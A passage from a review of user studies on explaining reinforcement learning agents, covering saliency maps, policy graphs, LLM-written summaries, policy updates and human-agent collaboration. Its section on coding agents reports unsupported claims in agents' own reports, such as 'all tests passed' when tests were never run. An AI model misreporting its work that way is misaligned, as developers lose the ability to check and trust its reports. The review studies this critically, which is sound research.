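| Explanation | Correct (guessing: 25%) | People with at least one correct answer | People with three or four correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar situation | 53.0% | 91 | 44 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 87 | 9 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 72 | 8 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 67 | 5 |

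If all 100 people had guessed, about 68 would have had at least one correct answer and about 5 would have had three or four. The results for saliency maps almost exactly match these numbers. Saliency maps also did no better than the next-action sentence, which is close to the minimal baseline that Gyevnar and Towers recommend.

The most successful explanation was a video of the agent playing. Huber and colleagues likewise found that seeing well-chosen behaviour helped people more than seeing what had influenced it. But people who watched the videos still confused goals that lead to similar play. When the agent's goal was to eat dots, people named power pills and ghosts in 46 answers and were correct in only about 41. When its goal was to lose a life, they were correct in 45 answers, but named power pills and ghosts in 28 and survival in 21.

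The reward forecasts worked mainly for one goal. People recognised the agent that was trying to lose a life 50.5% of the time, probably because it was the only one with negative rewards, so they could identify it by the minus sign. Accuracy averaged about 30% for the other three goals. To tell these apart, people had to work out how often each goal would produce a reward.

With the next-action sentence, people recognised the surviving agent 46.5% of the time, but partly because they tended to choose that answer. They chose survival in 144 of 400 answers, although it was correct in only about 100. They chose power pills and ghosts only 59 times. The researchers suggest that people preferred to believe the agent was trying to survive or eat dots, and were reluctant to believe it wanted to die.

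Saliency maps consistently misled people, whose most common answer was wrong for every goal. When the agent's goal was to eat dots or to survive, people most often answered that it was trying to eat power pills and ghosts. When its goal was to eat power pills and ghosts, they most often answered survival, and when it was trying to lose a life, they most often answered eating dots. People seem to have assumed that the agent was pursuing whatever the map marked, as a human player might.

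### Confident answers that were wrong

After each answer, participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale. After each set of four questions, they rated how well the explanation had helped them understand the agent's goal. In the next table, a confident answer is one that a participant marked "confident" or "very confident".

| Explanation | Confident answers out of 400 | Share of these that were correct | Average rating of understanding (1 to 5) |
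|---|---|---|---|
| Similar situation | 271 | 57% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 180 | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 220 | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 188 | 24% | 3.23 |

People were confident in more than half of their answers about the next-action sentence, and nearly three-quarters of those confident answers were wrong. They rated this explanation almost as highly as the videos, even though they were nearly twice as accurate with the videos. The reward forecasts came second for accuracy but were rated last for understanding. They were the most technical of the four explanations, and people may have rated them lower because they were hard to follow.

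Confidence predicted accuracy only with the videos, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. The exception was five "very unconfident" answers, four of which were correct. With the next-action sentence, "very confident" answers were the least accurate, at 21%. A supervisor's confidence therefore seems to be a useful guide only if the explanation contained the information they needed, and the supervisor can't check whether it did.

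People who spent more time overall tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was weak (0.325). Prior knowledge of AI or the game, age, gender and education together explained only 22% of the differences between people.

The study had weaknesses that could make the explanations look worse than they are. Several participants said the task or the explanations confused them, and the study didn't check for people who clicked through without reading. Careless answers would push every score towards 25% and weaken any link between confidence and accuracy. But the same people did much better with the videos, so carelessness can't fully explain the results.

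People may also judge an explanation's usefulness differently depending on what they need it for. Heinrich, Keshavarzi and Arslan (2026), in *Explain Decisions, Not Just Predictions! An Evaluation Of AI Agent Transparency*, compared descriptive, generative and causal explanations of reinforcement learning agents, and found that people's views of their usefulness differed between predicting an agent's behaviour and understanding it. In a separate test without users, the researchers found that the causal explanations, which present behaviour as a chain of cause and effect, were not always faithful to the agent. An operator could therefore find such an explanation useful and still misunderstand the agent's behaviour.

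### A known goal and an unknown competence

Knowing an agent's goal can help users rule it out for some jobs. Someone who wants a high score in Ms. Pac-Man shouldn't choose an agent that earns reward only for power pills. But the participants in the coffee study knew exactly what the agents were supposed to do, and they couldn't tell from that whether the agents could still do it after someone moved an object.

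An agent's goal and its competence can also be hard to separate. If Pac-Man runs into a ghost, it may be a poor player trying to survive or a good one trying to die. In 21 answers, people mistook the agent that was trying to lose lives for one that was trying to survive. They misjudged its competence as well as its goal, because they treated deliberate deaths as failures. To work out a goal from behaviour, people have to assume that the agent is reasonably good at pursuing it. The agents in the goal study sometimes made moves that looked poor to a human who knew their goal, and the researchers suspect that this made their goals harder to identify.

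To test whether an explanation conveys both an agent's goal and its ability, researchers could train a strong and a weak agent for each goal, then ask people which goal an agent is pursuing and how often it will succeed from a given position. If an explanation improved only the answers about goals, it might help a developer find a badly written reward, but an operator would still not know when to take over.

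## Explaining behaviour in words

Viewers have to interpret a saliency map themselves, and they often get it wrong, whereas a sentence can state the conclusion directly. A passenger who reads "the car changes lanes when the one ahead is slow" knows what to expect, and one who reads "it often crashes in heavy traffic" would know when to take over. A policy network doesn't contain such sentences, so a person or another program has to write them, and they help only if they match what the network does.

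Some programs build explanations from phrases that people wrote in advance. Others give a language model a record of the agent's behaviour and let it write freely.

### Turning a policy into a labelled graph

*A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) describes CAPS, a program that draws a policy as a graph. Each node stands for a group of similar situations and has a label in English. The arrows show which actions the agent takes in those situations, how likely each one is, and where it leads.

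Their main example is Mountain Car, a standard test task. A car at the bottom of a valley is too weak to drive straight up the hill to the goal, so it has to rock back and forth to build up speed. CAPS works in five steps:

1. A user lists simple statements about the task, such as "on the left slope" or "moving right quickly".
2. CAPS records up to 500 steps of the trained agent's behaviour, including its actions and state values.
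3. It sorts the recorded states into groups with a decision tree, which can produce a few large groups or many small ones.
4. It counts how often the agent took each action in each group and which group came next.
5. It labels each group with the statements that are true of enough of its states.

To decide how many groups to use, CAPS looks for the lowest value of

value error + average entropy + λ × number of groups

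The value error is large if a group's average state value doesn't fit the values of the groups that follow it. The entropy is high if the agent acts differently in states that share a group. The setting λ penalises large graphs, which are hard to read.

The labels are only approximately true. Suppose a statement must hold in more than 30% of a group's states to be included in the group's label. If the car is moving left slowly in six of ten states and standing still in the other four, the label will include "moving left slowly or not moving". If the split were eight to two, the label would leave out "not moving" and be wrong for two of the ten states. Liu and colleagues accept this because an older method, which required a statement to hold in every state, often produced no label at all.

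Each node also shows how many more steps the agent needs to finish and how likely it is to fail. A separate neural network, trained on about 100,000 records of the agent's behaviour, estimates the chance of failure. For example, when the car is high on the left slope and moving left slowly, the agent never accelerates, needs 47 more steps and has a 0% chance of failing. Few explanations give a failure rate for a condition that a user can recognise.

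### What people could read from the graph

Liu and colleagues trained deep agents for five tasks and tested the Mountain Car graph with 163 online workers. Each worker saw one picture of the car. Those who had a graph chose the node that matched the picture, and the researchers then told them the correct node. Everyone predicted the car's next action.

| Graph shown | People | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct |
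|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Older graph without labels | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Older graph with pictures | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

Without a graph, people did far worse than random guessing among the car's three actions. Most probably expected it to accelerate towards the goal. The CAPS graph corrected this mistake and was significantly better than both older graphs. However, the older graphs had no text and also grouped the states differently. Testing a CAPS graph without labels would have shown how much the words contributed.

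The second study came closer to testing competence. Students used an interactive version of the graphs for Mountain Car and a simple grid task, and for one question they had to give the agent's chance of failing from the start. In the two tasks, 98% and 94% of them answered correctly. But the graph displayed this number, so the question tested whether they could find it. The study also had no comparison group.

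The students could then ask up to three "what if" questions about other situations. By the end, confidence in understanding the agent had risen for 48% of them in Mountain Car and fallen for 18%. In the grid task it rose for 29% and fell for 20%. (The paper's abstract reports larger effects than its tables, which are the source of the figures here.)

### Tracing a choice to its sources of reward

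A user who sees an agent take a strange route may want to know why it didn't take the obvious one. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, answer such questions by comparing the two routes. Their approach resembles reward decomposition, but leaves the agent itself unchanged. While the agent trains, developers train an extra network on the same experience for each source of reward. This network, called an influence predictor, learns

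U(s,a) = |r| + γ max U(s′,a′)

Here r is the reward from that source alone, and the maximum works as in Q-learning. The absolute value makes a penalty count as a strong influence instead of a negative one. In one test, γ was 0.5, so a penalty of −1 had an influence of 1 if the agent could incur it with its next action, 0.5 if it was two actions away, and 0.25 if it was three.

Suppose an agent goes up and the user asks why it didn't go down. The program simulates both routes and averages each influence along them. If the route down passes close to a dangerous blue square, its influence along that route might be 0.5, 1 and 0.5, which average 0.67. If the route up stays farther away, the values might be 0.125, 0.25 and 0.125, which average 0.17. The program then fills in a template to explain that the way down passes through regions influenced by dangerous blue obstacles and that "going up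 feels safer".

A later version, *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2025), explains that the words come from developers, who attach a phrase to each reward, such as "fall down stairs" to a penalty of −1. The program can mention only dangers that someone has named, which also prevents it from inventing any.

The sentences can still mislead. Because the formula always takes the maximum, the influence predictor is calculated as if the agent will head straight for the source of reward. A strong negative influence therefore means that a danger is near, not that the agent is likely to run into it. An agent that had walked past a staircase a thousand times without falling would get the same warning as one that often falls.

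Alabdulkarim and colleagues also checked how well the influence predictors matched the agent. For each action, they subtracted the negative influence from the positive one, then chose the action with the highest result. This matched the agent's choice 72% of the time, and 83% when at least one influence was fairly strong. In Crafter, a more complex survival game, they used 15 influence predictors. The combined values differed from the agent's own values by about 3% over nine runs, all on the same map.

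### Predicting which way the agent will go

The 2022 version tested the explanations on 81 online participants in four groups of about 20. A deep agent had to cross a room to a green square while avoiding certain coloured shapes. Participants predicted three times whether the agent would go up or down, without knowing which shapes were dangerous. The researchers arranged for everyone's first prediction to be wrong, so there was something to explain. After each prediction, participants saw the correct answer, and three of the groups also saw an explanation.

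| Explanation | Second prediction correct | Third prediction correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence about influences | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| Average action values of both routes | 81% | 81% | 67% |
| Map of the agent's values | 79% | 79% | 63% |
| None | 75% | 70% | 55% |

People who saw the sentences did significantly better than people who saw no explanation. They also did better than people who saw the other two explanations, but not significantly, which is unsurprising with such small groups.

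The task mainly required people to learn which shape was dangerous, and they could read that in the sentence. A note reading "blue squares are dangerous" might have worked just as well, but no group received one.

In a survey afterwards, people gave the sentences the highest average ratings for everything except helping them judge when to trust the agent and when not to. That was probably the most important question in the survey for someone supervising an agent.

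The 2025 version reports two human studies, in which people predicted the agent's actions better with these explanations than with other standard types.

### Summaries written by a language model

Phrases written in advance limit what a program can describe. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) instead have a language model read a log of the agent's behaviour and summarise its strategy. They tested the method on seven agents in small grid worlds. Six were trained with PPO, a common deep reinforcement learning algorithm, and one chose its actions at random.

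The researchers ran each agent 50 times. At every step, a rule-based program described in words what the agent could see and what it did, and logged these descriptions with the reward so far. GPT-4 Turbo received the log and a description of the task, and wrote ten summaries. The researchers converted each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged the ten lists. They used the summary fifth closest to this average, because the closest ones tended to be too general and the farthest too specific.

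The language model is given the log but not the policy network, so it can report that the agent usually turns right at a wall, but any reason it gives is a guess. Some users didn't realise this. One wrote that the text had revealed "many strategies and code that the agent is using", although the agent has no such code.

The summaries also seem to be a poor guide to competence. In one task, an agent had to find a key and unlock a door. A version that could see everything in front of it succeeded in 93% of 500 test runs, and a short-sighted version that saw only a 3 × 3 area succeeded in 77%. Admoni and colleagues list three insights from each agent's summary and mention no failed runs in any of them. According to one insight, the short-sighted agent finds keys and doors efficiently, although at that success rate about 11 or 12 of its 50 logged runs should have been failures. They do mention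 as a weakness that an agent dodging moving balls sometimes made unnecessary turns in crowded areas, but that agent succeeded in every test run.

A simple program could calculate the success rate from the same log and add it to the summary.

To check for invented content, Admoni and colleagues recruited six graduate students who train reinforcement learning agents. Each watched about two minutes of video per agent and wrote a summary. The language model's summaries covered 81% of the students' points on average. The students then judged the points they hadn't made themselves, and 82% of the language model's points counted as correct. Both percentages count partial matches as half.

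Admoni and colleagues conclude that very little of the content was invented. One clear example was a claim that an agent frequently checked for walls in its path and in adjacent tiles. Every student who judged this claim rejected it. But with a score of 82%, almost a fifth of the content was unsupported. Some of it may be true but not visible in two minutes of video. Comparing each claim with the full log would be a better check.

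### Preferring a summary and learning from it

Admoni and colleagues compared their written summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos in a study of 192 people, after excluding 8 others. Participants watched two minutes of an agent in the key-and-door task, then rated a written summary and a video summary of it. They rated the text higher for clarity, usefulness, accuracy and every other quality in the questionnaire, and 75.5% chose it as the better way to understand the agent's overall behaviour.

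The next task tested what people had learned from the summaries. Participants received either text or video summaries of the agent with full vision, the short-sighted agent and the random agent, and matched each summary to one of three 20-second recordings of different agents. Both groups did better than guessing, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any agent (p = 0.31, 0.39 and 0.41). However, people with text were significantly more confident in their answers for the short-sighted agent.

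People may still prefer text for good reasons, such as being able to read it at their own pace. But their strong preference for it didn't lead to better matching, and the task didn't test competence.

### The same rules as a tree, a text and a program

Text can also be accurate and still hard to use. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, tested this by presenting the same driving rules in four formats:

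- a decision tree
- a paragraph of text, which a program generated from the tree
- a simplified text with indentation
- a program made of if-else statements

The car's policy was a decision tree, not a deep network, and was chosen from 200 policies that people had specified. All four explanations were therefore completely faithful to the policy, so any difference between them came from the format.

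Each of 231 online participants saw one format. They watched a one-minute video of the car on a motorway, which ended in a crash or at a finish line. They then watched four short clips and predicted what the car would do next, such as moving right and speeding up, or keeping its speed and hitting the car ahead. After reading the explanation, they answered the same four questions again.

People with the tree got about 1.3 more of the four questions right than people with the simplified text, and about 1.1 more than people with the ordinary text. The researchers also measured how much a score that included confidence changed from before the explanation to after it. Each right answer added between 0.2 and 1 point, depending on the person's confidence, and each wrong answer subtracted points on the same scale. Compared with the simplified text, the average change was 2.5 points higher for the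 tree and 1.4 points higher for the program. Both differences were significant.

In contrast, people rated the simplified text significantly more useful than the tree or the program. They also found both texts and the tree easier to use than the program. None of the formats significantly affected trust.

A tree may work better than text because a reader can follow one branch and ignore the rest, instead of searching for the relevant sentence. Simplified text did relatively better among people with little computer science experience, a group that probably includes most end-users. A supervisor choosing between displays should therefore test them on the people who will use them.

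People whose opening video showed the car crashing had a worse attitude towards the explained agent, although the same policy produced both opening videos. Their predictions were no less accurate.

### Explaining a failure or remembering the game

A language model may know a test environment from its training data. Lunar Lander, a simulated moon landing, appears in many papers and tutorials, so a model could write a plausible account of a crash without using the record of that crash. *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?* (Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues, 2026) tested this with failures of deep Q-networks, 44 in Lunar Lander and 47 in Frozen Lake, a game in which the agent crosses slippery ice with holes in it.

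For Lunar Lander, the language models received the last 50 steps before each failure, including the craft's position, speed and angle. For Frozen Lake, they received the last move and the map before and after it. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 each explained every failure twice, once with a short prompt and once with the environment's full documentation. The researchers then disguised Lunar Lander by removing its name and reversing the order of the numbers that describe each state, and had the models explain the failures again.

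GPT-5 graded all the explanations on six qualities. For correctness, it compared them with an explanation written by a person.

With the disguise, GPT-5's and Llama 3.2's explanations became less correct, while their scores for qualities such as helpfulness and conciseness stayed about the same or rose. This combination is the main danger for users, who can see that an explanation is clear but can't easily tell that it is wrong. DeepSeek-R1's explanations improved on every measure, including correctness.

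Suntharamoorthy and colleagues consider the drop in correctness consistent with GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 relying on memory. But the disguise also removed information that might have helped a model interpret the numbers. The differences were fairly small, and the models may still have recognised the task. A better test would change the game's physics, for example by making the left engine push the craft the opposite way. An explanation from memory would then be predictably wrong.

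Short prompts led to better scores overall than prompts that included the full documentation, mainly because the explanations were more concise and followed the instructions more closely. Llama 3.2, the smallest model, was the only one whose correctness improved with the longer prompt.

The study included no users, and GPT-5 may have favoured its own explanations when grading. But one of the researchers read all the explanations and found the grades mostly reliable. Newer models may do better than those tested.

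Users learn little about an agent's competence from an explanation of one failure, even a correct explanation. In Frozen Lake, the agent sometimes slips sideways, so it can choose a sensible move and still fall into a hole.

### Agents that write their own reports

Some agents now describe their own work. For example, a coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands for a software developer, then writes a message about what it did. The developer may read only this message. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such messages with automatic logs of the agents' actions in 5,851 real sessions.

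The study doesn't specify whether the agents were trained by reinforcement learning. Companies often use it as one stage in training language models, but the study can't show how it affected the reports. The study had no human participants, and the usual readers of these reports are programmers, who can check the code themselves.

The analysis had three steps:

1. A language model split each agent's final message into separate claims, such as "fixed the login bug".
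2. A program matched claims to actions in the log by looking for the same file name or command. A language model handled most of the claims that these rules couldn't match.
3. The researchers counted the share of logged actions that matched at least one claim.

In the 5,115 sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could analyse this way, reports mentioned an average of 9.4% of the actions. The method makes a low figure almost inevitable because each claim could match only one action. The typical session had 59 actions and four claims, so its report could cover at most 7% of the actions. A claim such as "updated all the tests" would count as one action even if the agent had edited 20 files. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that a report has to be shorter than a log.

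In another test, a language model used the reports to reconstruct how many actions of each type the agent had taken, such as reading or editing files. Its reconstructions scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is perfect. But a user doesn't need to know about every file the agent opened, so false claims are a bigger concern than omissions.

Some claims had no support in the log. According to one report, all tests had passed, but the agent had only searched the test files, not run them. According to another, the agent had uploaded its changes, but the log contained no upload.

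The study can't establish how common such claims are, because the automatic check by a language model was unreliable. The model accepted 67% of 99 claims, while a person who read the same logs accepted 36%, and the two agreed on only 56%. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusions from the model's overall figure of 35% unsupported claims. The disagreement is also a reason for caution about other studies that use a language model to grade explanations, including the one on Lunar Lander.

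The agents' plans also influenced their reports. When an agent had followed its plan, its report tended to match the log. The further it had departed from the plan, the more closely the sequence of actions in its report resembled the plan rather than the log (a correlation of 0.55). A user may therefore get a less accurate account of work that didn't go as expected. This result concerns only the types of action and their order, so it doesn't show that the reported outcomes were false.

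A user can learn from such a report what the agent claims to have achieved and sometimes which files or commands to check. The report's completeness hardly helps the user spot bad work, because reports left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions when the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. A report on one session also can't show how often the agent succeeds at that kind of task or which tasks it tends to get wrong.

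Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest showing the report next to the plan and the log, and marking any claimed result that the agent never checked. A developer who saw that mark beside "all tests pass" would know to run the tests.

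## Whether explanations improve decisions about the agent

People can answer questions about an agent correctly and still make poor decisions about it, but few studies have tested those decisions. In the Pong study, people only said whether they would take control. The supervisors who approved or cancelled delivery runs worked with a planner rather than a deep network. In other studies, people had to accept or reject a new version of an agent, work alongside one, or approve its plan.

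### Accepting or rejecting an updated agent

When users correct an agent, the resulting update may fix one mistake and introduce others. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested whether people notice the new mistakes. Their agent moved around a grid, gaining 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and losing 2 for a red ball, 3 for entering lava and 0.1 for each step. They pretrained six deep policies with PPO, each with different preferences, such as a stronger or weaker aversion to lava.

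Each participant went through five rounds:

1. The participant watched the agent on one board, meaning one layout of balls and lava.
2. The participant corrected any moves they disagreed with.
3. A program looked at policies similar to the current one and picked the one that agreed most often with all the corrections so far.
4. The participant saw the old and new policies side by side.
5. The participant accepted the new policy or kept the old one.

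The study had four groups, which differed in what they saw at step 4. One group saw both policies on the board they had just corrected. Another saw them on a board drawn at random from a set of 18, and a third saw them on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. The control group read only that the agent had been updated, and received the new policy automatically. After exclusions, 280 people remained, with 62 to 76 in each group.

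A choice counted as correct if the chosen policy had the higher average score across the 18 boards. People who saw the most different board did significantly better than every other group. Their advantage over the same-board group was largest when the new policy was not an improvement. In those cases, they chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 42% for the same-board group. The same-board group accepted most of the updates they should have rejected, although the researchers had warned participants that updates could make the agent worse.

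The corrected board is misleading because the program chose the new policy to match corrections made there. In the control group, updates raised the score on that board in 74% of cases, but the average score in only 65%. People who saw demonstrations on that board were better at judging the agent's performance there. They also rated the demonstrations higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent. Overall satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups that saw demonstrations.

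The p-values for the overall comparison (0.003 or lower) are probably too small. The statistical test seems to have counted each choice separately, although each person made several. (The reported test statistic is 24,771. With one value per person, it could not exceed 73 × 62 = 4,526.)

Showing the board where two policies differ most can also mislead. Suppose a new policy scores 1 point more than the old one on 17 boards and 10 points less on the last. The new policy is better by an average of 7/18 ≈ 0.4 points, but the program would show the one board where it does worse. Solomon and colleagues acknowledge that their way of choosing boards may not work in other environments.

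To find the board on which the two policies differ most, the program has to score both policies on many boards. Showing people the two average scores would have answered the question, but no group saw them. In practice, an agent often learns from feedback because nobody has written down exactly what the user wants. The program would then have no reliable scores, so it could neither show the averages nor find that board.

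After the five rounds, participants decided whether they or the agent should play the next game, with a bonus that depended on the score. People who had seen the most different boards delegated most often. They did so significantly more than the random-board group (p = 0.02, one-sided), but the differences from the other two groups were not significant. Their agents were also better, averaging 9.77 points, compared with 9.02 for the random-board group and 8.11 for the control group. The group that saw the most different boards was the only one in which people who delegated had significantly better agents than people who played themselves.

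Solomon and colleagues interpret this as a sign of better-calibrated trust. But they don't report how well the participants themselves played, so readers can't tell whether delegating was the right decision. On average, participants in every group rated the agent as less skilled than they were. If those ratings were right, many of the people who delegated gave up part of their bonus.

### Cooking with an agent that announces its next task

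A person working in a team with an agent has to keep adjusting to what it does. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, studied this in Overcooked-AI, a game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. Their agent had a hierarchical policy in which a Manager, trained with PPO, chose among twelve subtasks, such as picking up an onion, and Workers carried them out. The program turned the Manager's choice into a sentence like "I want to put onion in pot".

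In pilot tests, constant messages overwhelmed people. The final version gave a message only when the person blocked the agent's path, when the agent started an essential subtask or switched to a new one, or when it had travelled a certain distance. Messages were at least six seconds apart. One group read them on the screen, another heard them, and a control group got none. Everyone played four 80-second sessions.

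The study found no statistically significant benefit from explanations. The 14 people without explanations averaged 125 points, and the 24 with explanations averaged 114 (p = 0.136). People who read the messages scored about the same as people who heard them.

Fernandes and Sardinha acknowledge that their sample was too small for the effects they observed. They had planned for about 30 people because they expected a large effect, but the difference they found was about half a standard deviation. A study with groups of 14 and 24 would detect a true difference of that size only about 30% of the time. Raising this to 80% would take around 60 people in each group.

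The 95% confidence interval for the effect of explanations, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from a loss of 25 points to a gain of 4. This range doesn't establish that the messages did harm, but it makes a large benefit for these players unlikely. Most of them were experienced gamers, who may have been able to anticipate the agent without help.

Scores rose by 11.2 points per session with spoken messages, 8.0 with written ones and 5.4 with none. These differences were not significant either. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people learn faster. But they also describe the groups' final performance as equivalent, which implies that the groups with explanations started lower. The messages may have distracted people at first, or weaker players may have ended up in those groups by chance.

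Several people in the text group said they hadn't noticed the messages until later sessions. People who heard the messages tended to trust the agent less (p = 0.100), possibly because the Manager sometimes switched subtasks after announcing one. A longer version of the paper, *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), concludes that spoken explanations sustain a partnership only if the agent does what it announced. The messages told people only what the agent was about to do, not which subtasks it did badly.

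### Driving and fighting alongside deep agents

*Decisions that Explain Themselves* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2022) reports much better results for its system, LangXRL. The system hides one object at a time from a deep agent and measures how much the agent's action probabilities change. It then fills in a template with what the agent observed, what it did and the result, for example that it saw a pedestrian moving right and braked to avoid them. Users can also edit what the agent observed and see how its behaviour changes.

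The 14 participants were seven developers of reinforcement learning models and seven end-users of those models. All took the collaboration tests, in which they replaced one of the agents. In a driving simulator, they drove one car to a destination among cars that the agents controlled. In StarCraft II, they controlled one unit in a team of agents.

| Test | After LangXRL | After the older method |
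|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination without a collision | 90.3% | 68.4% |
| Won the StarCraft II battle | 65.2% | 51.5% |

The older method also produced sentences, but it learned them from explanations written by people who watched the agent, and it had no interactive display. No group worked without explanations, so both systems might have helped, or the older one might have made people do worse. Every participant used both systems, and Wu and colleagues don't mention varying the order. If people used LangXRL second, practice could explain some of the improvement.

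The figures are also doubtful. The abstract gives improvements of 25.1% and 16.9%, but the differences in the table are 21.9 and 13.7 percentage points, or 32% and 27% in relative terms. If all 14 people completed ten episodes with each system, as the procedure describes, none of the four percentages in the table is possible. Wu and colleagues report no significance tests for these results and no separate results for end-users.

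Another of their tests was closer to supervision, but only the developers took it. The researchers replaced ten of the driving agents' decisions with bad ones and asked the developers to find them. With LangXRL, the seven developers together found 61 of 70, or 87%, compared with 66% with the older method.

An explanation could help users recognize when to be careful with an agent. One participant, for example, concluded that the driving agent always ignored bicycles coming from the right, and planned to be very careful when using it. The study did not test whether the participant was right, or whether believing this prevented any collisions.

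### Approving and supervising a language model's plan

Some agents write out a plan before they act, so a person can approve or change it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this approach with 248 online participants and an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model long since surpassed. The agent used simulated tools for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking flights, chosen so that its plan was correct for three and flawed for the other three.

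Participants were divided into four groups. One group only watched, one could edit the plan, one could supervise the steps, and one could do both. Supervising meant approving each action, asking the agent to try again, or specifying a different action.

After reading each plan, participants said whether they trusted that carrying it out could produce a correct outcome. The researchers graded the plans from 1 to 5, and scored each answer as follows:

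calibrated trust = 1 if the person trusts a plan graded 5 or distrusts a plan graded below 5, and 0 otherwise

They scored trust in the execution the same way, using the actual result instead of the grade.

Calibrated trust in the plan averaged 0.50, and letting people edit the plan did not raise that score. Half the original plans were flawed, so someone who trusted every plan would also have scored 0.50. The next table shows the answers of the 63 people who only watched, calculated from the published scores.

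| Task | Plan | People who trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set an alarm | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

Trust hardly depended on whether the agent would succeed. He et al. suspect the plans misled people because they were clear, well organised and covered most of what the user had asked for. The currency plan, for example, put two transactions into one step, but the software could perform only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction.

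The table also shows a problem with the measure. People were asked about the outcome, but their score depends on how the researchers graded the plan. A person who trusted the credit card plan scored 0 even though the agent usually paid the bill correctly, and a person who trusted the trip plan scored 1 even though the agent nearly always chose an unsuitable itinerary.

Trust in the execution doesn't have this problem. People who only watched the agent averaged 0.66, while trusting every result would have scored 0.54. Watching the agent therefore seems to have helped somewhat. Supervising the steps made no significant difference.

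Giving people control over the agent had mixed effects. Editing the plan raised the share of correct currency exchanges from 0% to between 10% and 13%, but some people made the correct plan for the alarm wrong. Among people who did not supervise the steps, the success rate for the alarm task fell from 95% to 75%. Supervision raised the share of correct results for the trip to Japan from 3–6% to 22–23%.

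Across all six tasks, people who could both edit and supervise got 56% of results right, and people who only watched got 54%. The difference was not significant. The researchers paid the first group for ten extra minutes, and control over the agent generally increased people's workload and lowered their confidence.

These results are hard to apply to agents trained by reinforcement learning. A deep network that steers a car or adjusts a particle beam doesn't normally write a plan, so a person has no plan to approve. It may also act too often for anyone to check each action, while the tasks in this study needed only a few actions. A fluent but wrong explanation of such an agent might mislead people in the same way as a fluent but wrong plan, but the study did not test this.

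### What a sound test needs

To test whether an explanation improves decisions, researchers need some cases where the agent does better than the person and some where it does worse. If the agent is always better, people should always delegate, and an explanation that inspired blind trust would get the best results. In the example of dry and wet jobs, a test with only dry jobs would have this flaw.

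Watching the agent also has to cost something, such as time, money or attention that the person needs for other work. Suppose an agent does 100 jobs and fails in 10 of them unless somebody is watching. Each failure costs $50, and watching a job takes $2 of a supervisor's time. A table of success rates shows that 8 of the 10 failures happen in 30 night jobs, and an explanation narrows these down to 20 jobs. (All the figures are invented.)

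| What the supervisor watches | Failures | Cost if watching is free | Cost at $2 per job watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | $500 | $500 |
| Every job | 0 | $0 | $200 |
| The 30 night jobs | 2 | $100 | $160 |
| The 20 jobs picked out by the explanation | 2 | $100 | $140 |

If watching is free, the supervisor should watch every job, and no explanation can improve on that. If watching costs $2 per job, the explanation saves $60 compared with watching every job. But the table of success rates alone saves $40, so the explanation adds only $20. In a study without a group that sees only success rates, the full $60 would appear to come from the explanation.

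The example also shows why researchers should measure what the person and agent achieve together, including the effect of any takeovers. Counting how often people take over or delegate doesn't show whether those decisions were good. Researchers should also measure what the person and the agent each achieve alone, because if either one outperforms the team, it would be better to leave the work to that one.

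| Study | Agent sometimes worse than the person | Group shown only success rates | Cost for watching | Scored by joint result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solomon and colleagues | Unknown | No | No | Partly |
| Fernandes and Sardinha | Unknown | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wu and colleagues | Unknown | No | No | Yes |
| He and colleagues | Probably | No | Partly | Yes |

Solomon and colleagues included harmful updates, so people had good reason to reject some of them. But the researchers scored the final agents and how often people delegated, not the points earned by whoever played the last game. In the cooking game, messages appeared while the clock was running, so any distraction lowered the team's score. In the study by He and colleagues, the researchers measured workload but did not subtract it from the results. Their participants improved some tasks and spoiled others, which suggests that the agent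 was worse than the person in some cases and better in others, though nobody did the tasks alone.

None of the four studies met all the conditions, and none had a group that saw only success rates. Such a group could have done very well in the update and plan studies. Anyone who read that the agent had never completed the currency exchange would have had little reason to trust its plan.

### Open questions about users' trust

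In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models as agents, without human participants, and listed open questions about users. One is how the interface, the agent's statements of confidence and the quality of its explanations affect trust. In particular, they ask whether people would judge an agent better from its measured reliability than from its own statements of confidence. A study that included a group shown only the agent's success rates would help answer this.

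They also ask which signs of uncertainty non-experts can understand and act on. An agent could state its confidence as a percentage or as high, medium or low, or it could signal uncertainty by asking a question or offering alternatives.

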